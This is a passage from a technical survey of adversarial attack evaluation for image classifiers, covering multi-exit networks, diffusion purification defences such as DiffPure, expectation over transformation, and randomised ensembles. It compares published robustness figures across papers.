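| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 48.30% | 44.20% | 4.10 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 28.96% | 22.88% | 6.08 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 33.30% | 30.56% | 2.74 points |
| ImageNet | 5 | 32.37% | 29.98% | 2.39 points |

The average attack is stronger on every dataset. It is also stronger against an ordinary adversarially trained network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.91% under the max-average attack and 40.04% under the average attack. The researchers had trained all these networks on max-average images, which could have made that attack look weak. But the average attack was still stronger when they trained the defended CIFAR-100 network on average-attack images instead. That network had 21.60% accuracy under the max-average attack and 15.63% under the average attack.

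These are the clearest wins for averaging on multi-exit networks. The attack raises the mean loss over the same exits whose mean accuracy is measured, so its objective matches the evaluation metric, as with DEQ-Large's averaged readout.

The paper also measured how often an attack on one exit fools another, using CIFAR-100 images that every exit had classified correctly. In the network without distillation, attacks fooled their target exit 77% of the time on average and each other exit only 24% of the time. Attacks transferred best between neighbouring exits late in the network. Those on exit 6 fooled exit 7 in 42% of cases, while those on exit 1 fooled it in only 13%. Of the single-exit attacks, those on exit 4, the middle exit, had the highest mean success rate across all seven exits, at 34%. Because attacks transfer so little, an attacker who needs to fool many exits has good reason to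 include all of them in the gradient.

The defence lowered transfer to 20%, which the researchers attribute to the exits learning different wrong classes. But it also lowered the success rate on the target exit from 77% to 61%. As a fraction of that rate, transfer hardly changed (31% before and 33% after), so most of the improvement seems to come from the exits being harder to fool in general.

### A stronger optimiser with the wrong test for success

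*NEO-KD* also adapts AutoAttack to multi-exit networks by replacing the usual loss with the mean loss over all exits. The adapted attack was much weaker than PGD with the same loss, though it should have been at least as strong. On CIFAR-100, the defended network had a mean accuracy of 22.82% under 100-step PGD and 39.35% under AutoAttack. The network with ordinary adversarial training had 18.05% under PGD and 37.98% under AutoAttack.

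The likely cause is that the adapted attack treats an image as adversarial only if all seven exits get it wrong. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails, as in the flawed transfer test of SODEF. A perturbation that fools six exits would therefore be discarded, and all seven exits would be tested on the clean image. PGD always returns its last image, so each exit that image fools is counted. Keeping the image that fools the most exits would fix the problem.

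Another reason to treat the paper's AutoAttack figures with caution is that, for the defended network, they match its Carlini–Wagner figures to the hundredth of a point at all seven exits, which suggests a copying error.

An attacker who knows which exit will produce the output can do better than either the average or the max-average attack by targeting that exit. In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier evaluations overestimated robustness because they always attacked a fixed set of exits, which might not be the ones the defender used. They tested seven architectures on three datasets with an evaluation that reduces this mismatch, and their estimate of robustness under AutoAttack was 13.52% lower than that of previous methods.

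A reduction of that size matters for the main claim of *Triple Wins*, that early exits can make a network more robust as well as faster. Hu and colleagues' best multi-exit ResNet had a robust accuracy of 43.32%, only 1.03 points above an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-38. Xu and colleagues still found that a defender can benefit from several exits. They treated the choice of exits as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The resulting defence was up to 5.58% more robust than a single-exit network with the same backbone.

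### Adding hidden layers to an attack on an ordinary network

An ordinary network has no early exits, but a white-box attacker can add them. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, did this in an attack called LAFEAT. They froze the defended network and trained a small classifier on the output of each residual block, a group of layers in a ResNet. During the attack, they combined the class scores from one of these classifiers with the network's own scores:

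z = β · z_out/σ_out + (1 − β) · z_mid/σ_mid

Here z_out and z_mid are the scores from the output and the hidden layer, and β sets the balance between them. The margin σ is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score. Dividing each set of scores by its own margin makes this difference exactly one in both, so neither set dominates because of its scale. The attack then follows the gradient of the usual loss on z.

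If the hidden layer's classifier is already wrong, LAFEAT drops it for that step and uses only the network's output. A plain sum of losses instead tends to favour the layers that the attack has already fooled. LAFEAT also stops as soon as the network itself misclassifies the input. For most of the defences, the most useful hidden layer was the second-to-last residual block.

LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on all 20 of the CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested, with a lower worst-case cost (6,000 forward passes per image instead of 8,300). Most of the gains were tiny:

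| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| Neural level sets | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.81% |
| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |

The median gain over the 20 defences was 0.13 points, and the largest was 2.26 points, against the stylized defence. The larger gains came mostly on defences where ordinary PGD had performed badly. On four CIFAR-100 defences, the gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 points.

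Even these small gains don't all come from the hidden layers. LAFEAT also uses a different loss, a shrinking step size, momentum and a separate attempt for each wrong class. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of the hidden layers separately on a PGD-trained network. The network's accuracy was 47.06% under ordinary PGD, 41.21% under their attack without hidden layers, and 41.05% under their attack with them. The hidden layers account for only 0.16 points of the six-point drop. Part of that 0.16 may come from extra attempts, since the version with hidden layers tries up to ten values of β on each image and succeeds if any one works.

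A broader test over 14 defences seems to contradict this result. Yu and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four components of their attack, and adding hidden layers always lowered average accuracy more than adding any other component. But PGD had given misleading results on several of the 14 defences, and large drops on a few of these could account for most of the average drop. The single network in the earlier result had ordinary adversarial training, which leaves the output gradient mostly reliable.

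Yu and colleagues also attacked only a hidden layer of several defended networks, then tested the resulting images on the whole network. PGD aimed at an early layer often lowered accuracy far more than PGD aimed at the output. The gradient at the output was misleading, and attacking a single hidden layer was enough to get around it without any averaging. AutoAttack achieved most of the same reduction without using hidden layers, lowering the accuracy of the neural level sets defence from 79.83% to 40.22%.

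### When a plain average beats the model's own output rule

Some defences combine their layers' predictions in a way that makes the output gradient hard to use. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attached classifiers to many layers of a network and found that attacking one classifier reduced its accuracy to zero but only partly fooled the others. They built a defence on this difference using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the layers' scores and then returns each class's third-highest score across the layers.

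Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, broke the defence by attacking a version that replaced CrossMax with the plain mean of the layers' scores, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. AutoAttack had left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, and PGD on the real defence left 54.0% and 34.6%. Attacking the plain-mean version left 32.6% and 22.2%. Further improvements, including averaging over the defence's random changes to the input, lowered accuracy to 11.3% and 13.8%. Each test used only 100 images, but the results varied by about two points between runs, far less than the effect of replacing CrossMax.

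Here an averaged gradient beat the exact gradient of the model's own prediction, the reverse of the result on DEQ-Large's final readout. This is probably because CrossMax takes each class's score from only one layer at a time, so the exact gradient leaves out most of the other layers and changes abruptly when a different layer moves into third place. The averaged gradient gives every layer a steady influence, and an image that fools most of the layers also fools CrossMax.

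Zhang and colleagues compare averaging with the full output rule, but not with an attack on a single layer. A single-layer attack would probably do worse, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that such attacks only partly carry over to other layers, and CrossMax was designed to ignore one or two layers that disagree with the rest.

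## For diffusion purification, do combined intermediate signals beat the exact gradient?

Purification defends a classifier by cleaning each image before it is classified. In diffusion purification, a generative model adds noise to the image to mask any adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise over many small steps. Like an equilibrium model's solver, the purifier passes through many intermediate states, and a white-box attacker can take a signal from any of them. But here an attacker with enough computing time can also get the exact gradient through every step, so experiments can test whether intermediate signals add anything to it.

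### How purification works

The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It first mixes the image x with random noise ε:

z₀ = √γ · x + √(1 − γ) · ε

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. It then removes the noise in m steps:

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + hₙ(zₙ) + fresh noise

where hₙ comes from a network that has learned which direction leads from a noisy image towards more natural ones. On CIFAR-10, m is 100. An ordinary classifier reads the last state, zₘ, which should look like the original image without the perturbation. The noise makes each run different, so attackers usually average their gradients over several runs, which is expectation over transformation.

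### What the exact gradient already contains

Write gₙ for the gradient of the classifier's loss L with respect to the state zₙ, and Hₙ for the matrix of derivatives of hₙ. The last of these gradients, gₘ, is the classifier's own gradient at the purified image. The chain rule carries it back one step at a time:

gₙ = gₙ₊₁ + Hₙᵀgₙ₊₁

Applying this rule m times gives

g₀ = gₘ + Hₘ₋₁ᵀgₘ + Hₘ₋₂ᵀgₘ₋₁ + … + H₀ᵀg₁

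and the input gradient is √γ · g₀. Each term after the first is the contribution of one denoising step. Its weight, gₙ₊₁, already allows for everything that happens afterwards. If later steps would erase the change that step n makes, gₙ₊₁ is small in that direction and the term nearly vanishes.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a substitute that takes less compute than the exact gradient. It runs the purifier forwards but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient, which keeps gₘ and drops every other term. Averaging the gradients at all the states would instead overweight the steps nearest the classifier. With 100 steps there are 101 vectors, from g₀ to gₘ, and the last denoising step's term appears in 100 of them, while the first step's term appears in only one.

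Adding a separate loss at intermediate states changes the objective. If D is the added loss and λ its weight, the attack maximizes L + λD instead of the original loss L, and its gradient is ∇L + λ∇D. For a small enough step within an ℓ∞ budget, no direction raises L more than the sign of ∇L. The added loss can still help if it leads the attack, over many steps, to a region where L is easier to raise, or if the attacker's estimate of ∇L is poor.

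### Affording the exact gradient

Ordinary backpropagation would record every operation in all 100 passes through a large network, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation that rebuilds the states backwards from the purified image and computes the gradient along the way. Memory use stays constant, but the rebuilt states can drift away from the ones the purifier passed through. Under this attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64% with a standard WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16.

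*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint with a surrogate, a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. The attacker can use ordinary backpropagation on the surrogate, then test the resulting images on the full defence. For GDMP, a variant that uses the input image to guide the denoising, Lee and Kim cut each of four rounds from 36 denoising steps to six. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 81.45% under BPDA.

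Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient with less memory. The attacker first runs the whole purifier without recording its operations, saving only each state and its noise. Then, working backward from the last step, the attacker reruns each step with recording on, carries the gradient back through it, and discards the record before moving to the previous step. Memory holds only one step's record at a time, plus the saved states and noise, which are small images. Rerunning the steps roughly doubles the computing time.

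### DiffAttack's added loss

Kang, Song and Li (2023) argued in *DiffAttack* that the classifier's loss gives a poor gradient even when the attacker can compute it. Purification runs a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers and can vanish or explode. The gradient of a loss at an early denoising step passes through fewer layers.

They considered a weighted average of classification losses at several intermediate states, the closest analogue to the gradient ensemble for equilibrium models. They rejected it because the intermediate states are noisy images, and a classifier trained on clean images gives unhelpful gradients on them. Training a separate classifier for each noise level would have taken too many resources.

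Their added loss measures the distance between the image in the noising stage and the image in the denoising stage at the same noise level, averaged over randomly chosen steps. The attack is optimized to increase this average. Spreading the chosen steps over the whole run worked better than concentrating the same number at either end.

This loss rewards a bad reconstruction whether or not the classifier misclassifies it. Kang and colleagues prove a bound that links a large distance to large errors in the purifier's model of natural images. But a purifier can distort the background behind a dog and still leave the dog recognisable. Kang and colleagues also warn that a large λ can obscure the direction towards a misclassification.

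DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy far below the figures from the adjoint method, but it also changed how the attacker computes the gradient. It backpropagates through one segment of the purifier at a time, which is a form of checkpointing. The table compares its results with those of attacks that improved the gradient without adding a loss. The last row comes from *ADBM* (2024), which used checkpointing.

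| Attack on DiffPure | Added loss? | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | No | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim's surrogate | No | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack | Yes | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| *ADBM*, exact gradient | No | – | 45.83% |

On each classifier, an attack without the added loss came within about half a point of DiffAttack. These figures come from different experiments, so the close match is partly luck. Every accuracy Kang and colleagues report for their attack is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests they used 128 test images or fewer. With 128 images, the standard error is about four points. Still, most of the 24-to-26-point drop seems to come from the better gradient.

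### The same attack with and without the added loss

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, compared DiffAttack with plain PGD on 512 CIFAR-10 images, purifying each attacked image ten times and averaging the accuracy. PGD was the stronger attack, leaving lower accuracy on both DiffPure (52.73% against 57.60%) and GDMP (49.41% against 52.83%).

That comparison doesn't isolate the added loss, because their version of DiffAttack runs inside AutoAttack, which uses a different optimiser from PGD. A third defence helps to separate the two effects, because they attacked it with AutoAttack without the added loss. PGD won by even more there, 17.99% to 32.56%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PGD lost to DiffAttack by 1.2 points on DiffPure and 1.6 on GDMP, and to plain AutoAttack by 3.9 points on the third defence. On each dataset, the same optimiser won with or without the added loss,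 so the optimiser probably explains the ranking.

Wang and colleagues' attack, DiffHammer, combines signals from different random runs instead of different steps. It estimates which runs a single perturbation could fool together and gives those runs more weight in the average. To save time, it adds up the weighted gradients at the purified images and backpropagates the total through only one representative run. DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.54% and GDMP's to 41.64%, well below their accuracy under PGD.

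Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the gradient code behind these results. DiffHammer's backward pass took steps twice as long as the forward pass's but reused its states. On a test image, the resulting error was about as large as the gradient itself. Some other code probably let rounding shift the time values between the two passes. Earlier attacks on GDMP also left out the gradient terms that come from guidance. A guided purifier uses the input at every step, and each use adds a term to the exact gradient.

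Kassis and colleagues fixed the errors and reran the attacks on 256 images per dataset. One of their scores counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels all ten purified copies correctly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, DiffAttack reduced robust accuracy by this measure to 33.79% on DiffPure and 37.70% on GDMP. With the corrected gradient, it reduced robust accuracy to 15.63% and 3.91%, respectively.

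They also ran AutoAttack with only the corrected gradient, which is the clearest available test of the added loss. The majority score is based on the most common answer among the purified copies.

| Defence and dataset | Score | Exact gradient alone | With added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | All ten correct | 17.19% | 15.63% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Majority of ten | 39.45% | 39.45% |
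| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | All ten correct | 7.03% | 3.91% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Majority of ten | 16.80% | 14.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | All eight correct | 21.09% | 25.00% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | Majority of eight | 32.81% | 42.21% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the loss makes the attack succeed on zero to eight more images out of 256, which could easily be chance. On ImageNet, it makes the attack succeed on ten fewer images by one score and 24 fewer by the other. That is the largest difference in the table, but it comes from one classifier and one purifier, and a different λ might have reduced the harm. Correcting the gradient had a much larger effect, lowering DiffAttack's own figures by 18 and 34 points.

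Kassis and colleagues explain the result with a theorem showing that an attacker who backpropagates through the purifier and averages over random runs already steers the purifier's output towards misclassification. They conclude that additions such as DiffAttack's are unnecessary. The theorem establishes that the exact gradient accounts for the purifier, but it does not rule out that another objective could help a hundred-step attack find a better adversarial example, so the case against the added loss depends on the experiments.

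DiffHammer's advantage also shrank with the corrected gradient. Under the majority score, it was three images better than the plain attack on DiffPure and 22 images worse on GDMP. When all ten copies had to be correct, it was 18 images better on DiffPure (10.16% against 17.19%) and two images worse on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues attribute the 18-image gap to random variation but treat the 24-image gap on ImageNet as evidence against DiffAttack, although the two gaps should be given similar weight.

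Even attacks that aim for the exact gradient can give very different results. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used checkpointing, and counted an attack as successful if any of 20 purifications of the final image failed. When Kassis and colleagues repeated that evaluation with their own code, they measured a robust accuracy of 30.86% for DiffPure, 25.39 points lower than in the original evaluation. An evaluator who claims to have the exact gradient should check it against ordinary backpropagation on a purifier short enough to fit in memory.

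### What MEFA adds

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, report a much larger advantage for the exact gradient. Their attack, MEFA, uses checkpointing and the ordinary classification loss. They ran it on 510 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, saved the attacked images, and tested them separately with one purification or with the average of 50. They also reran DiffAttack and tested its images the same way.

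The score-based defence in the table, DiffPure, follows a differential equation. The discrete defence removes noise in a fixed sequence of steps, and the energy-based one uses a different kind of generative model.

| Defence | Attack | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based diffusion | MEFA | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Score-based diffusion | DiffAttack, rerun | 55.49% | 61.57% |
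| Discrete diffusion | MEFA | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Discrete diffusion | DiffAttack, rerun | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| Energy-based | MEFA | 7.84% | 6.08% |
| Energy-based | BPDA, rerun | 44.14% | 49.80% |

With 50 purifications, MEFA beats DiffAttack by 18.82 points on the score-based defence, or 96 images, and by 32.36 points on the discrete one. Test-set noise cannot explain gaps this large. But Kang and colleagues had published much lower figures for DiffAttack, 46.88% on the score-based defence and 54.69% on the discrete one. Against the published 46.88%, MEFA leads by only about four points.

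Du and colleagues attribute such discrepancies partly to scoring. A random defence sometimes misclassifies an image by chance. Some attacks record a success at the first misclassification, although the defence may classify the same image correctly on the next run. Averaging 50 purifications removes most of this chance effect, because it pushes each image's classification towards the answer that most runs give. Averaging lowered accuracy under MEFA and raised it under DiffAttack, so DiffAttack's images probably often fooled only a minority of runs. The published and rerun figures also come from different test images.

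The comparison changes several other things along with the added loss:

- **The gradient.** Du and colleagues report that DiffAttack's code uses the adjoint method on the score-based defence. If so, the test sets an exact gradient against an approximate gradient plus an added loss. They say that the code for the discrete defence is approximate too, but the fragment they print does not show this. It multiplies the output of the noising stage by the incoming gradient and differentiates the sum, which is a standard way to apply the chain rule exactly.
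- **The saved image.** MEFA's figures in the table use the image with the highest loss. An attack that saves the first image to be misclassified keeps a weaker one, and Du and colleagues show an example in which the loss was much lower at that point than later.
- **The purifier.** On the discrete defence, clean accuracy with 50 purifications was 92.94% in MEFA's pipeline and 89.80% in DiffAttack's, so the two attacks did not face quite the same defence.

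Another of their reruns suggests that the gradient accounts for much of the gap. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, which has no added loss, left the score-based defence 50.59% accurate on the same 510 images, eight points higher than under MEFA but 11 points lower than under DiffAttack. It took about four minutes per image, compared with 18 for MEFA. The adjoint attack took 23 minutes per image and barely worked, leaving 91.67% accuracy on a smaller sample, far above the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had reported for it.

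MEFA therefore gives good evidence that an exact gradient beats the older attacks as people ran them. It gives little evidence about the added loss, because Du and colleagues did not run MEFA with it. Kassis and colleagues made that comparison and found no reliable benefit. Their results also weaken the original argument for intermediate losses. If gradients vanished or exploded badly over 100 steps, the exact gradient alone could not have reduced DiffPure to 17.19%.

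### When the exact gradient is uninformative

The energy-based defence shows that an exact gradient can still be useless. Its network assigns each image an energy U, which is low for natural images, and the purifier repeatedly moves the image downhill while adding noise:

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − (η²/2) · ∇U(zₙ) + η · noise

where η sets the step size. The defence takes 1,500 such steps. Backpropagating through one of them multiplies the gradient by I − (η²/2)∇²U, where ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives of U.

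The original defence used an activation function made of two straight lines. The network is therefore linear within small regions of input space, and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Every Hₙ in the chain rule is then zero, so the exact gradient through all 1,500 steps is gₘ, the same vector that BPDA uses. This gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the image, but not how the purifier responds to a change large enough to cross into another region.

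Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy network with a smooth activation. On that network, attacking with the exact gradient reduced accuracy to 6.08%, while BPDA reduced it only to 49.80%. The original evaluation had reported 54.90% under BPDA for the network with straight-line activations, so the fall from 54.90% to 6.08% reflects changes in both the attack and the model. The smooth network is clearly not robust. The original may be just as weak, but showing that would require attacking it with a signal other than its own exact gradient, such as the smooth network's gradient.

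## When a defence is random, does averaging over its draws work?

A diffusion purifier adds fresh noise on every run, so the gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) removes this effect by averaging gradients over many random draws. This works well when the noise obscures a single weakness, but it can fail when the defence selects at random between classifiers with different weaknesses, even if the attacker computes the average exactly.

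### Expectation over transformation

Let r stand for everything the defence draws at random, and let L(x, r) be the loss on image x with that draw. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of r but not the value the defence will draw. A natural objective is then the expected loss:

J(x) = E[L(x, r)]

Differentiation is linear, so the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

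∇J(x) = E[∇ₓL(x, r)]

This is immediate for a finite number of possible draws, and it also holds for continuous noise if the loss is smooth enough. The attacker estimates the right-hand side from n independent draws:

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ)

The average gradient over n draws is an unbiased estimate of ∇J(x) for any n. If the gradient with respect to one colour value has variance σ² across draws, its average has variance σ²/n, so quadrupling the number of draws halves the typical error.

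An ℓ∞ attack needs only the sign of the gradient, but an unbiased estimate can still have the wrong sign. Suppose the true gradient at some colour value is 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one draw, and the errors are roughly normal. A single draw then has the wrong sign 46% of the time. Averaging 25 draws reduces this to 31%, 100 draws to 16% and 400 draws to 2%.

PGD also does some averaging, because each step uses a new draw and wrong signs at different steps partly cancel in the accumulated perturbation. A hundred steps with one draw each require as many gradients as ten steps with ten draws each, so plain PGD should get more steps in a fair test of EOT.

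Attackers can run the averaged form of PGD from a standard software library, which Kim (2020) describes in *Torchattacks*. Kim credits the method to a 2019 critique of a randomised defence.

### Noise injection and feature smoothing

Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns how strong the noise should be. It shows none of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested it with EOT anyway. They trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten-step PGD, using 25 draws per step for the averaged version. These results are for a budget of 4/255:

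| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Noise on weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise on weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise on layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, including six transformers. All 16 looked more robust than their noise-free counterparts under plain PGD but were less robust when the attack used EOT. A one-step attack with EOT exposed this weakness in only nine of them, so the attack needed several steps as well as several draws.

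The averaged attack computed 25 times as many gradients, and Popovic and colleagues do not report plain PGD with 25 times as many steps. More steps alone might have exposed part of the weakness. The defence would still be weak, because accuracy under any valid attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from EOT on a different noisy defence. Their network adds noise to its features just before the final layer and takes a majority vote over 100 draws. With 100-step PGD, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.00% using one draw per step and 54.60% using 100, and on CIFAR-100 it was 29.16% and 30.08%. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that the ordinary gradients were already reliable. The Square attack result supports this conclusion, because the attack was much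 weaker than PGD, leaving 70.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Single draws would be enough in this experiment because the noise passes through only one layer, training rewards the network for consistent predictions across draws, and a hundred PGD steps already include a hundred draws.

The same defence can also give no label when the vote is too divided. On the CIFAR-100 images it labelled, accuracy was 47.83% under plain PGD and 54.01% with 100 draws, so averaging made the attack six points weaker. The expected loss doesn't reflect whether the defence will label an image, which may be why a better estimate of its gradient did not help.

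### Two boundaries at right angles

A randomised ensemble holds several classifiers and picks one at random for each input. The attacker wants to minimise expected accuracy, the probability that the chosen classifier is right. With only two or three classifiers, the attacker can compute the expected loss and its gradient exactly, with no sampling error. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that an attack using this averaged gradient can still miss an adversarial example.

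The problem already appears with two linear classifiers in a plane. Place the image at the origin, let the attacker move it by (δ₁, δ₂), and give the classifiers the scores

f₁ = d − δ₁ and f₂ = d − δ₂

The defence picks one of two classifiers, each with probability one half. A classifier is correct while its score is positive. The two decision boundaries meet at right angles, and each lies at distance d from the image. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.

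At the origin, the two loss gradients have the same length and point along different axes. Their average points along the diagonal, so a step of length 1 in that direction moves the image 0.707 towards each boundary. An attacker who targets only the first classifier moves the image 1 towards that classifier's boundary with the same step length.

If d is 0.6, the diagonal step crosses both boundaries and the single-target step crosses one, so averaging is the stronger attack. If d is 0.9, the diagonal step crosses neither boundary, while the single-target step still crosses one and halves the expected accuracy.

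A better optimiser would not fix this. With the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᶠ) and d = 0.9, the diagonal step gives a summed loss of 1.203, compared with 1.086 for the single-target step. The diagonal point has the highest summed loss within the budget, so extra steps and random restarts lead back to it. The summed loss increases as the image gets closer to both boundaries, but accuracy falls only when the image crosses one.

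Changing the scale of the scores changes where the error occurs. The table includes the same losses with both scores multiplied by five, which makes the classifiers more confident. The last column gives the average probability that these more confident classifiers assign to the wrong class.

| Distance d | Step | Classifiers fooled | Summed loss | Summed loss, scores × 5 | Mean error probability, scores × 5 |
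|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Diagonal | 2 | 1.496 | 1.993 | 0.631 |
| 0.6 | Single-target | 1 | 1.351 | 2.176 | 0.464 |
| 0.9 | Diagonal | 0 | 1.203 | 0.646 | 0.276 |
| 0.9 | Single-target | 1 | 1.086 | 0.985 | 0.317 |

With the original scores, the summed loss ranks the steps correctly at 0.6 and wrongly at 0.9. The larger scores reverse this, because one very confident mistake then outweighs two slight ones. The mean error probability ranks the steps correctly in both cases. As the scores grow, it approaches the fraction of classifiers fooled, but its gradient becomes flat almost everywhere and harder to follow.

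### The formal proof

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it always finds an adversarial example when one exists and every classifier labels the original image correctly. To prove that averaged-gradient PGD is inconsistent, they use two classifiers with opposite weight vectors, w and −w, and the same positive bias b. The image is again at the origin, and the ℓ2 budget is twice its distance to either boundary.

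Moving the image along w by the full budget fools one classifier. But if the attack starts from a perturbation δ with w·δ = 0, both scores equal b, and the two loss gradients have equal length and opposite directions. Their average is zero, so the attack never moves.

The proof establishes inconsistency, but the attack in it fails only when it starts exactly where w·δ = 0. This is true of the unaltered image but almost never of a random start. From any other start, one classifier has a lower score than the other and therefore a larger loss gradient, so the attack moves towards fooling that classifier and succeeds. The right-angle case at d = 0.9 is more serious, because there the attack fails from every start if it runs to convergence.

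Dbouk and Shanbhag also give a more general explanation. For linear classifiers, each step of the averaged attack is the same as a PGD step against one imaginary classifier whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the real classifiers' weight vectors, and the defence may never use a classifier like it.

### Attacking the classifiers in turn

Their alternative is called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. For linear classifiers it works as follows:

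1. Sort the classifiers from the most to the least likely to be picked.
2. Find the direction and distance to the next classifier's nearest boundary.
3. If that boundary is within reach, add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool the classifier, and rescale the result to the budget.
4. Compute the expected accuracy, and keep the new perturbation unless accuracy has risen.
5. Return to step 2 until every classifier has had a turn.

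For neural networks, ARC approximates each classifier as linear near the current image and repeats the whole pass many times with smaller steps. It still uses gradients to propose each change, but it decides whether to keep it by checking accuracy, the quantity the attacker cares about.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers, but it may not find the best perturbation. In the right-angle example at d = 0.6, the single-pass version first fools one classifier, then turns so far towards the other that it no longer fools the first. It ends near (0.54, 0.84) with only one classifier fooled, whereas the averaged step fools both.

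Their main target was boosted adversarial training, a 2020 method that trains two networks. The first gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second is trained only on images that fool the first. The defence picks the first about 90% of the time. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Architecture | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, averaged PGD | Random pair, ARC |
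|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under the averaged attack, the random pair appeared 9 to 15 points more robust than a single network, but under ARC it was less robust in every row. ARC also beat the averaged attack by 14 to 16 points under ℓ∞ on the other three datasets tested.

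The table exaggerates how much worse the pair is, because it compares networks under different attacks. ARC also reduced the first ResNet-20 alone to 42.36%, so under the same attack the pair is 1.65 points worse instead of five, but the second network still adds no robustness.

A plain single-point attack would have exposed much of this. Attacking only the first ResNet-20 reduces that network's accuracy to 45.66%. If the defence picks it 90% of the time, the pair's accuracy is at most about 51%, even if the second network makes no mistakes, compared with 61.10% under the averaged attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag confirm that attacking the first network alone beats every averaged attack they tried when the defence picks that network at least 80% of the time.

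The averaged attack probably wasted its budget on the second network, which falls to 0% accuracy when attacked directly. That network's loss is easy to raise, so it can dominate the sum despite its 10% weight. The reported 61.10% implies that the first network was still at least 57% accurate on the averaged attack's images.

Stronger optimisation did not help. The averaged attack's figure went from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random start, and to 62.95% with ten random restarts. Restarts can only raise the expected loss, so these results fit the explanation that the loss is the wrong objective. Averaging the networks' raw scores instead of their losses made little difference.

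Averaging looks better against an ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained to have different weaknesses. An attack aimed at one network reduces its accuracy to zero but leaves the other two about 87% accurate, so attacking a single network would leave the ensemble roughly 58% accurate. The averaged attack did much better, reducing the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, but ARC reduced it to 14.88%.

When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the networks independently, each with ordinary adversarial training, the gap between ARC and the averaged attack was relatively small. Similar networks tend to share adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that standard PGD without averaging broke randomised ensembles whose members shared an architecture, because the images it found worked on every member. The same attack could fail against a more diverse ensemble.

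### Vanishing gradients in Bayesian networks

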